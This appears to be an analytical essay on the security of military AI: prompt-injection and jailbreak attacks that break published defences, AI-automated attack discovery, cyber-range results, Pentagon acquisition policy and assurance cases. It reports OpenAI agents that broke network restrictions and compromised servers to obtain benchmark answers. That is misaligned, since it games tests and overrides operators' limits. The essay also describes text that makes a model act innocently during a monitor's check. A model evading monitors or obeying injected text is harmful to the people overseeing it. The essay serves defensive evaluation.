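- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. Training then strengthens whatever worked.
- Search attacks keep a pool of promising texts, have a language model rewrite them, and retain the best.
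- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the defences only change how the model receives its input. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document. Attacks from a standard list had success rates as low as 1%. The search attack had a success rate of over 95% against both defences, and contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful text presented the hostile task as a procedure that the model had to complete before it could help the user, and repeating the user's request does not protect against this.

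If a staff assistant with one of these defences read 1,000 hostile documents, about 10 would succeed at the old rate and more than 950 at the new one. The new rate applies to an enemy who can refine each document against a similar assistant and watch how it responds, so a crude mass mailing would succeed less often. But even the old rate was not very safe, because an enemy who plants 100 documents, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

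Training a model to ignore planted instructions did no better. Against one such model, MetaSecAlign, attacks from the standard list succeeded 2% of the time, and those found by the search succeeded 96% of the time. Four other defences were filters that check text for signs of an attack. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, and combining several filters did not stop it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

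The military can keep its defences secret, and the results for a defence called MELON give a rough idea of how much that helps. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time, because they could write text that told the model to behave innocently in the second run. Secrecy might help more in a classified system, where an enemy might not be able to try many texts and see what happened, as the attacker without inside knowledge could here.

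The study does not show how hard such attacks would be for a real enemy. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The prize money comes to $500 per challenge, but this leaves out the time of contestants who won nothing. Contestants could also watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked. An enemy who posts a false report in the hope that Maven will summarise it gets no such feedback, but could get some by rehearsing on a similar commercial model.

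People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant beat every challenge. A military that relies only on automated attack tools will therefore miss some weaknesses.

All of this fits the pattern of weak tests. The attacks used known ideas, and any designer with enough time and computing power could have tried them.

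### Defences broken and rebuilt in 2026

The same thing happened to JBShield, a jailbreak defence that examines a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. JBShield scores how harmful the request looks and how much the prompt resembles a known jailbreak. It raises an alarm only if both scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower only one. JBShield's designers had tested an attack that aimed to lower the first score and raise the second, and reported a success rate of 0%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) redesigned the attack so that it also suppressed the model's internal tendency to refuse. On one small language model, the new attack succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in its most successful set-up.

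Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks for consistent activity across several layers of the model. Their strongest attack on it, which used full knowledge of how it worked, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is encouraging, but most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had also passed an adaptive test by their own designers. Someone with no stake in the new defence may find an attack that succeeds more often.

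*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its prompt injections to each agent and defence, found that some defences still gave protection, especially those that work at the level of the whole system and do not depend on the model to recognise an attack. The benchmark had no inside access and learned only whether each attempt succeeded. The attacks' success rate also varied widely between tasks, so an average over many tasks may hide the result for the task that matters to a mission.

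### Whether AI speeds up the discovery of attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. Two of the same researchers later helped test whether language models could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers and the papers describing them. The best agent succeeded 75% of the time on the 24 that a training course had rewritten to be easy to follow, but no agent did better than 21% on the 51 taken from researchers' own, messier code.

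Those agents are old by current standards. More recently, *Claudini* (2026) used an agent to improve the attack methods themselves. The agent started with 33 existing methods and their results. It then proposed a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and read the outcome, repeating this cycle about 100 times without human help. One target was an OpenAI filter that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. The agent's best method got 32 of 40 dangerous requests past the filter, compared with 19 for the best existing method. The other target was the large version of MetaSecAlign. The agent's method, which it had developed on other, smaller models, succeeded in all 50 trials, compared with a success rate of 82% for the best earlier automated method.

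The two studies set different tasks, so the rise from 21% to 100% does not measure how fast agents are improving. MetaSecAlign's weakness was also already known, since Nasr and colleagues had defeated it with ordinary sentences. *Claudini* also gave its attackers the models' weights. An enemy would have nearly the same access if a military adapted a model that anyone can download.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. Agents that started with only one existing method did much worse. So far, these agents have mainly made known types of attack quicker and cheaper to improve. *Claudini* suggests that designers should, as a minimum test, run such agents against their own defences. A military buyer can realistically demand this, because a supplier can now get an adaptive test without finding one of the few experts who used to do them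 by hand.

Evidence of new attacks is stronger for conventional networks, which matter to military AI because an enemy who takes over the computer running a model doesn't need to deceive the model. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that both OpenAI models took control of AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Unlike in earlier simulations, AISI had not planted a way in. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

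GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range took five months to design, build and secure, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

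AISI attaches several caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the network, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders. Active defenders might have caught the models, and 15 hours would give them time. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A classified network cut off from the internet may resemble it more closely. But AISI points out that a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

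Tests on real products point the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports an incident outside a planned attack test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for the answers to a benchmark. They used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get round network restrictions and compromised servers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

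Attacks are also becoming cheaper to attempt. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a fixed amount of work on the weaker network from April. Each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not the attack succeeded. Anyone can download the two cheaper models and run them outside the developer's control. They trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on this test, though AISI warns that its findings do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

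Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several of them search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration errors. The models found a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it. But as Athalye and colleagues observed, an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that there is none.

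### When the protected system changes

A defence's test results apply only to the model and network it was protecting when it was tested. JBShield, for example, inspects two layers chosen for a particular model. Anyone using it with a different model would have to choose the layers again and repeat the tests. Any filters that stayed on Maven when the Pentagon replaced Claude would need new tests too.

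There is little published evidence on this kind of lapse, and some of it favours the defender. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) notes that updating a model can completely change how it responds to the same hostile prompt, so attacks that used to work may fail. Presumably, an update can also make a model vulnerable to an attack that an earlier version resisted. An enemy can save old attacks and retry them all after each update with almost no effort, while the defender has to repeat the whole test. The paper also presents a tool that uses language models to recombine parts of known attacks, which reduces the work of adapting them by hand.

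The configuration error in AISI's range is a related problem, because the network as built differed from the one planned. Specialists had spent five months on the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its design. An evaluator who checked only the plans would have missed the error.

### Patches, ciphers and equipment that lasts for decades

The US Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s and still uses it. Equipment that stays in service that long will probably face new attacks, cheaper attacks and several changes to its own software. Two older fields have long experience of such problems.

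Engineers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software by changing the faulty lines of code, though *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* points out that a patch that stops one exploit may fail against the next. A trained model has no faulty lines to change. Developers can add the attack to the training data, but this often stops little beyond the examples used, as the twelve defences showed. Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used, but language models still read instructions and documents as one sequence.

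There are far too many ways to phrase a hostile request for anyone to test them all, so Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, advises operators to keep looking for new ones and updating their rules. Vassilev also extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no finite set of rules can block every hostile prompt. The advice doesn't depend on this argument, which doesn't establish its conclusion. The statements that the proof shows to be unprovable concern the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without proving any of them. For example, a filter that blocks everything would stop every hostile prompt, though it would be useless.

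Defending equipment includes being able to update its software. A drone that cannot be updated keeps the weaknesses it had when it left the factory, while enemies keep learning. The military also needs the training data, the tools and people who understand them for as long as the drone is in service, which may be longer than the supplier stays in business.

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. They often base a scheme on a stated mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently, and they leave an enormous margin of safety. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

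A margin like that protects against attacks that become cheaper over time. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, over 30 years, and an attack that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $30 at the end. For the same money, trying every 128-bit key would still take some 300 million years. In less than eight years, the falling cost would offset the 13-fold increase in computing that protects Derya and Sunar's new defence. Nasr and colleagues likewise say that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors is not secure in the way a good cipher is.

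No margin of this kind protects against a new method of attack. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, intended to resist quantum computers. In July 2022 it was still a candidate for a standard from the US agency NIST. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest recommended setting in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a theorem from 1997. Mathematicians had studied the underlying problem for about a decade, so SIKE failed because someone found a new attack, not because earlier testing was weak.

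The damage was limited because SIKE's designers had stated what it relied on, so other researchers could quickly see which schemes shared the weakness. NIST had also chosen a method based on unrelated mathematics for standardisation that same month. Defences for AI models rarely rest on a stated problem that others can study separately, so when one fails, it is harder to tell which others will fail too.

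Engineers can prepare for a cipher to fail by building equipment that lets them replace it without redesigning everything around it. A military can build a drone so that its recogniser is just as easy to replace. But a newly trained recogniser lacks the record that comes with a new cipher, which many people, including rivals and hostile governments, have already tried to break.

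## Whether to field AI before its security is understood

No recogniser will build up the record of a good cipher, because its developers will have retrained or replaced it long before then. Commanders therefore have to decide how far to rely on AI while they know little about how it behaves under attack. The argument for caution has five premises:

1. Failures in critical missions are grave and often irreversible.
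2. The security properties of the AI are largely unknown.
3. Capable adversaries will look for weaknesses and may save them for a war.
4. A defence can lapse without its user noticing.
5. One model in wide use can fail everywhere at once.

Commanders should not rely on AI in these missions more than the evidence supports, but they can still field it. A unit can, for example, use a recogniser only to suggest where analysts should look first, which requires much less evidence than using it to declare a road safe.

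### Advice and the time to check it

Most military AI produces something a person can reject, such as a draft memo or a suggested target, rather than firing a weapon itself. A supply officer who finds a mistake in a summary can correct it the same afternoon. For most users of GenAI.mil, this is a good objection to the premise that failures would be grave, but their work is not a critical mission anyway.

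In targeting, a person can overrule an AI's advice only before the strike, and only if there is time to check it. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If one person checked each decision, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated its error rate at 10%, which would be about 3,700 people, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each case. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

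Bad advice can also go unnoticed until it matters. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, points out that a hacked server usually leaves signs, while planning systems "fail quietly". A model may misjudge an enemy's options for months, and the staff may discover this only during the kind of crisis they bought it to help with. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, so the warning applies to the company's own kind of product.

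### People and older machines get fooled too

Analysts, radars and conventional software also make mistakes and can be deceived, and an army could not operate if it refused to rely on anything an enemy could deceive. Kane and Chaudhry report that human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly in a 2024 evaluation by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The security of conventional networks is often unknown too, as AISI found with its hardened range.

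This is a good reason not to demand perfect security from AI, but it doesn't show how secure the AI is. In the same evaluation, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly. That figure is two years old, and Kane and Chaudhry say no one outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed. They give no score for Maven or the analysts against deliberate deception. Armies also have long experience of how people get fooled, and two analysts often make different mistakes, whereas a paint scheme that fools one copy of a recogniser will fool every copy that sees the same image.

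### What an enemy can reach, and for how long

The objection that an enemy may never get access to the model is strong for Maven's vision models, which no one can buy, but weak for the language models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the public models underneath through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An enemy with such a copy can practise attacks on it as often as they like without the supplier noticing.

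Defense One reported in November 2025 that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), trains troops in "counter-AI warfare". They learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed poisoned data into an opponent's systems, and to swamp battlefield computers with noise. The report is good evidence of what the PLA intends, but not that its methods work.

An enemy who saves an attack for a war takes a risk, because an update to the model may break it. If the model changes every month and each change has a 10% chance of breaking a given attack, the attack has only a 28% chance of still working after a year (0.9¹²). But an enemy with ten unrelated attacks has a 96% chance that at least one still works, and can look for new ones after every update.

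Frequent updates are also the best answer to the worry that a defence will stop working without anyone noticing, because a model that is replaced after a month leaves less time for that to happen. But each update makes the testers' evidence out of date as well as the enemy's attack, so the testers have to start again with every version to keep their evidence current.

### Eight suppliers instead of one

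Suppose ten units rely on one model, and an enemy has a 10% chance of defeating it. There is then a 10% chance that all ten units fail together. If each unit had a different model, with the same 10% chance of defeat and no shared weaknesses, the average number of failures would still be one, but the chance of all ten failing would fall to one in ten billion.

The Pentagon has gone from one supplier of leading AI on its most secret networks to eight. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the quick approval of rival companies as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point. Having several suppliers helps less when their models share a weakness. Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so the same few hundred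 poisoned documents could end up in several of them. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT everywhere doesn't add variety either, because every unit still depends on one model at a time. Each extra model also needs its own tests, and Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to run them.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The fullest official case for speed is the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026. Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He weighs slowness against imperfect systems in one sentence, telling the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

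He gives no estimate of either risk. Alignment usually means how far a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A recogniser can pursue exactly the goal the Army intends and still mistake a painted launcher for a bus, so it is unclear whether the sentence covers security. The public text does not discuss enemies who deceive or poison American models, though the classified annexes may.

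Hegseth tells the Pentagon's AI office to agree on a schedule with suppliers that lets it deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Because the public release comes first, an enemy could subscribe and practise on a similar model for up to a month before American troops receive theirs. He orders only one benchmark for the models themselves, for "objectivity", which he contrasts with ideological tuning.

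He also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs to run on a government network). A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, including tests required by Pentagon policy but not by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers such as testing now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This accounts for the risk of slow testing but not the risk of skipping tests.

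Still, delays in fielding weapons do lead to deaths. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems* quotes Hegseth as saying that if troops die because the Pentagon took too long to equip them, "we have failed". He was speaking at the National War College in November 2025 about all weapons, not only AI. In Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he complained that the Pentagon often took more than 300 days to approve a single requirements document. He said he preferred an "85% solution" today to a perfect one stuck in testing, and that his aim was "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

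Outside experts share much of this view. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn call the reforms long overdue and say that falling behind is now a far greater danger than overspending. But they warn that the reforms may go too far if they undermine the tests that show whether a new system works.

Ondrejka describes a recent case in which restrictions on AI hindered defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried had safety controls that blocked the work because the controls could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead ran a Chinese model on its own servers and finished the job in hours, when it usually takes days. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to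 capable models, but not for skipping testing, and Ondrejka also wants the government to build a rigorous test range for these models.

Hegseth's trade works well when the risk stays inside acquisition. If a truck has 85% of the range the Army asked for, its drivers know this and can carry extra fuel. But if a recogniser gets 85% of images right, the enemy can try to look like the other 15%. If the buyer skips the test that would have found those images, the troops take on the risk without knowing it, and the Pentagon has increased operational risk as well as acquisition risk.

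### What the critics would keep and change

Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its barriers, and they want it to go further by speeding up security approvals, which can take 12 to 18 months. By then, the supplier has often replaced the version under review. They would make quick provisional approvals the default for models that change often, with continuous monitoring afterwards.

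Kane and Chaudhry separate these approvals from capability evaluation. An approval addresses the danger that software poses to the network it runs on, while an evaluation checks whether the model does what its supplier claims and how it fails. They would keep evaluation compulsory however fast the approvals become, and would bar any model from a targeting cell until testers had compared its accuracy with that of human analysts. They also want independent testers to try prompt injection on each new version.

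Their case against skipping these tests is partly that it may not save time, since operators bypass tools they have learned to distrust. They also point out that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This suggests that waivers alone were not enough, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon would have met the deadline with better testing.

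Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* accuses the Pentagon of judging success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But those measures would not reveal an attack that the enemy is saving for a war either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), published before the strategy, argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and so lowered the standard for military AI. Hegseth's undefined term "imperfect alignment" is vague in the way the paper criticises.

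In June 2026 the White House partly addressed the critics' concerns with a memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders "rigorous" testing and verification as well as faster adoption (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum drops an earlier framework, which had banned some uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office to do the testing and directs no money to that work, a year after cuts to the Pentagon's own testing office. Nguyen is more favourable and sees an attempt to require both speed and safeguards, but adds that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it".

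### Doubts in the Chinese military

The argument that a race justifies fielding AI early is weaker if the other side has reasons to hesitate. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese-language papers from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of them, and defence industry staff wrote 16. The papers raise many of the worries in the argument for caution, including altered images, poisoned training data and the difficulty of knowing whether an enemy is already inside one's networks. Some authors thought it impossible to evaluate an autonomous weapon fully, because no one could test it in every scenario. Others worried that China lacks combat data for training because it has not fought a war for over four decades. Most believed that the United States was ahead, so experts in both countries feared falling behind the other.

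These papers are old, and Bresnick warns that their authors may not have known about the latest military work or been free to discuss it. More recent evidence comes from PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counts 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that insist on a human commander's final authority over AI. The newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share making this point rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Some of the articles are quite technical, including one that warns that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets.

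The newspaper has since raised a problem specific to chatbots, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, describes the article, whose author called this a "severe threat" to command decisions because a model might endorse a plan the commander already favours and ignore the alternatives. Lim points out that an official newspaper shows only what the PLA is willing to say in public, not what its officers privately believe.

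These doubts have not stopped the PLA from buying AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes many requests to suppliers for decision-support systems, including some for targeting. The PLA hopes such systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. Its doubts are therefore poor evidence that China would slow down if the United States did. But they do suggest that fielding AI first is a smaller advantage than the word "race" implies, because a rival that fields AI it can't verify takes on the same risks.

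### Comparing the losses from waiting and from fielding

The choice between waiting and fielding can be written as a sum. Suppose an army at war has a recogniser that finds missile launchers, and could spend a year attacking it in tests before using it. If the enemy can't fool the recogniser, it will save 40 lives during that year. If the enemy can hide launchers from it and does so, commanders will send convoys down roads that only look clear, and 400 more people will die than if the army had waited. Let q be the chance that the enemy has such an attack and uses it that year. The expected number of lives saved by fielding now is

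40(1 − q) − 400q = 40 − 440q

This is positive if q is below about 9%. At 1%, fielding now saves about 36 lives on average. At 30%, it costs 92.

The sum covers only one year because testers can also attack the recogniser while it is in service. After that year the army knows the same amount whether it fielded the recogniser first or waited, provided that it runs the tests and acts on them. The sum leaves out one practical reason to wait, which is that an army that fields first may lose interest in testing.

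These numbers are invented, but an army could estimate the 40 from exercises and the 400 from war games. It has no comparable way to estimate q, because random tests and trouble-free years in peacetime reveal little about an attack the enemy is holding back. Two reasonable officers could put q at 1% and 30%, and they would make opposite decisions. Both should raise their estimates a lot if a red team fools the recogniser within a week using only what an enemy could plausibly get, and lower them by a smaller amount if the red team fails.

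A greater risk of war doesn't change which choice is better either, unless units need the year to learn how to use the recogniser. It raises the expected numbers of lives saved and lives lost in the same proportion. If the army is at peace and there is a one in five chance of war that year, both numbers are a fifth of what they would be if war were certain, so the break-even point stays at 9%.

The army has more control over the 400 deaths that a successful deception would cause. Suppose it requires analysts to check each road with a different kind of sensor before a convoy sets out. The checks take time, so the recogniser saves 25 lives instead of 40, but a successful deception now causes 25 deaths instead of 400. Fielding is then the better choice for any q below 50%, and both officers can agree to it. But if the optimistic officer is right and q is 1%, restricted use saves about 11 fewer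 lives than unrestricted use would.

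## Assurance cases: written arguments that new evidence can overturn

Restricting how a unit uses a recogniser helps only if the unit knows which uses the evidence supports. Engineers record this in an assurance case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a case can fail in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. If it has claims but no evidence, there is no basis for confidence in it. If it has evidence but no claims, the testing has no focus and doesn't help anyone decide. If it has both but no sound argument connecting them, it only looks like assurance. They think the third failure is the main danger with AI agents, because an agent in service may not behave as it did under test.

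### The parts of a case

Suppose a base uses cameras and a vision model to warn its guards of approaching vehicles. The base, its test results and the attack described later are all invented. The case starts with a top claim, which is what the commander wants to rely on:

"In dry weather and daylight, the system raises the alarm for at least 95% of vehicles on the two approach roads before they are within 500 metres of the gate. This holds even if an enemy alters vehicles with materials on public sale and tries to swap the model file, provided the enemy has never had access to the model or its training data."

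The second sentence is the threat model. The case also needs context. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for a simulation of British airspace, describes context as the details that limit an argument's scope. Here those details include the camera positions and the model version. If someone moves a camera, the old test results may no longer apply.

Three supporting claims hold up the top claim:

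- Accuracy: the system misses at most 1% of ordinary vehicles. Staff drove a mix of cars, vans and trucks towards the gate 300 times, and the alarm came in time on every drive. By the rule of three, this supports the claim with 95% confidence.
- Resistance to altered vehicles: an enemy within the threat model cannot raise the miss rate above 5%. A red team spent three weeks trying paint, nets and printed patterns, then made 200 drives with its best design. The system missed two, which puts the miss rate for that design at no more than about 3%, again with 95% confidence.
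- Integrity of the model file: the base is running the model that the testers tested. At every start, the computer calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with the one the testers signed. Changing even one bit of the file would change the fingerprint.

The argument is that if these three claims are true, the top claim must be true. Every approaching vehicle is either ordinary or altered, so a system that misses at most 1% of ordinary vehicles and 5% of altered ones misses at most 5% of any mixture. The integrity claim is needed because the test results would mean little if the base were running a different model.

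The weaker steps are between the claims and their evidence. The 200 drives tested only one design, but the resistance claim covers every design an enemy might try, so the case assumes the enemy will not find a much better one. The fingerprint cannot reveal a backdoor that someone planted before the tests. The threat model assumes that nobody planted one, and the engineers should list this assumption as a doubt for the commander to accept or reject.

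A doubt or new fact that would break one of these steps if it were true is a defeater.

### From oil platforms to neural networks

Assurance cases began as safety cases in dangerous industries. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that each British offshore operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled its major hazards. This approach suits new technology because it doesn't require regulators to have written detailed rules first.

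Researchers at the University of York adapted safety cases to trained models in 2021 with a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the scope of the case and the model's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template argument for developers to complete. At the base, they would turn the 500-metre requirement into a maximum miss rate for the model at given distances and light levels, then show that the training photos cover those conditions. If they had no photos of vehicles driving into a low sun, they would discover this before training the model. AMLAS deals mainly with safety, so it would help the base more with its accuracy claim than with its resistance claim.

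Bloomfield and Rushby emphasize doubt more in their approach, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They limit a case to five kinds of building block and prefer deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, as in the split between ordinary and altered vehicles. They also ask a case's authors to search for two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between a claim and its evidence, so the claim may still be true but nobody has a good reason to believe it. The finished case lists the defeaters its authors considered and how they answered them.

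Authors who want a system approved may not search hard for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 counters this bias by having authors write counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Authors can also draw on defeaters from other projects. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts examples from published safety cases into types, although its usefulness to engineers is still untested.

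### A new attack on the base's cameras

Suppose a university group now publishes a pattern that anyone can print on a tarpaulin. In the group's tests, the pattern hid vans from three commercial detectors, not including the one the base uses. The researchers did this without having a copy of any of the three.

The publication is an undercutting defeater. The red team never tried anything like this pattern, so its failure to hide a vehicle is no longer a good reason to think that an enemy would fail. This doesn't prove that the base's system will fail, but under Assurance 2.0, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until the engineers resolve the doubt (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025).

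The resistance claim therefore no longer holds, and neither does the top claim, which depends on it. The accuracy claim still holds because the 300 drives used ordinary vehicles. The integrity claim also holds, but it is less reassuring than before because it means the base is running the model that the tarpaulin may fool.

The commander can still rely on the system to notice a lost delivery van, and the guards should still check every alarm. But they can no longer treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that no attacker is coming. Until the engineers resolve the doubt, the commander could post sentries on both roads. The engineers could also replace the top claim with a narrower one that their evidence still supports, that the system detects at least 99% of unaltered vehicles. Richard and colleagues likewise recommend narrower claims for AI agents. After reviewing 240 documented testing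 practices, they concluded that the record cannot support broad claims about how a whole system behaves, but could support narrower ones once the test methods mature.

The cheapest next step is to print the tarpaulin and test it. If the system detects the covered van on all 60 drives, its miss rate for this pattern is at most 5% with 95% confidence. That result answers the defeater and restores both the resistance claim and the top claim. If the system misses the van on 30 of the 60 drives, the result is a rebutting defeater, and the resistance claim is false.

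The developers would then probably retrain the model on photos of the tarpaulin. But the old evidence doesn't apply to the new model, so fixing the false claim would remove the evidence for the two claims that still held. The staff would need a new signed fingerprint and would have to repeat all 560 drives, which takes 11 days at 50 a day. If the red team needs another three weeks to look for weaknesses in the new model, the whole job would take about a month. That would use up the 30 days within which the Pentagon wants to deploy new models.

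### What three official frameworks require

The strictest of the three is the UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive in which "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. The ministry requires confidence in a system to match the reliance placed on it. Teams must analyse AI's particular safety and security risks, including poisoned data and misleading inputs, and cover them in the wider safety cases. They must tell the official responsible for the risk about any known weakness that remains, so the base's engineers would have to report the tarpaulin problem if they could not fix it. After an update, teams must test old behaviour as well as new. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, they must not adopt the AI.

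When AI replaces people or an older system, teams may argue that it is no riskier than what it replaces. This argument is reasonable for accidents but could mislead under attack. The base's system might outperform tired sentries on ordinary traffic but miss a van under a garish tarpaulin that any sentry would notice.

The ministry is open about how far its organisations are from meeting these rules. Its cover note calls the directive in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A June 2026 study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identified eight difficulties, including judging whether evidence and argument are adequate. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has made some progress with a handbook, described in Whittaker's *AI and Defence*,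 that has templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no revised version appears to be public yet.

In April 2025, Kapusta and colleagues proposed a process for the Pentagon based on assurance cases. Every system gets the same top claim, which follows their definition of assurance. Developers first break this claim into smaller ones, then establish assurance by testing and improving the system until the relevant people accept the case. To maintain assurance, they must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they identify a possible new risk, so the tarpaulin would trigger a reassessment.

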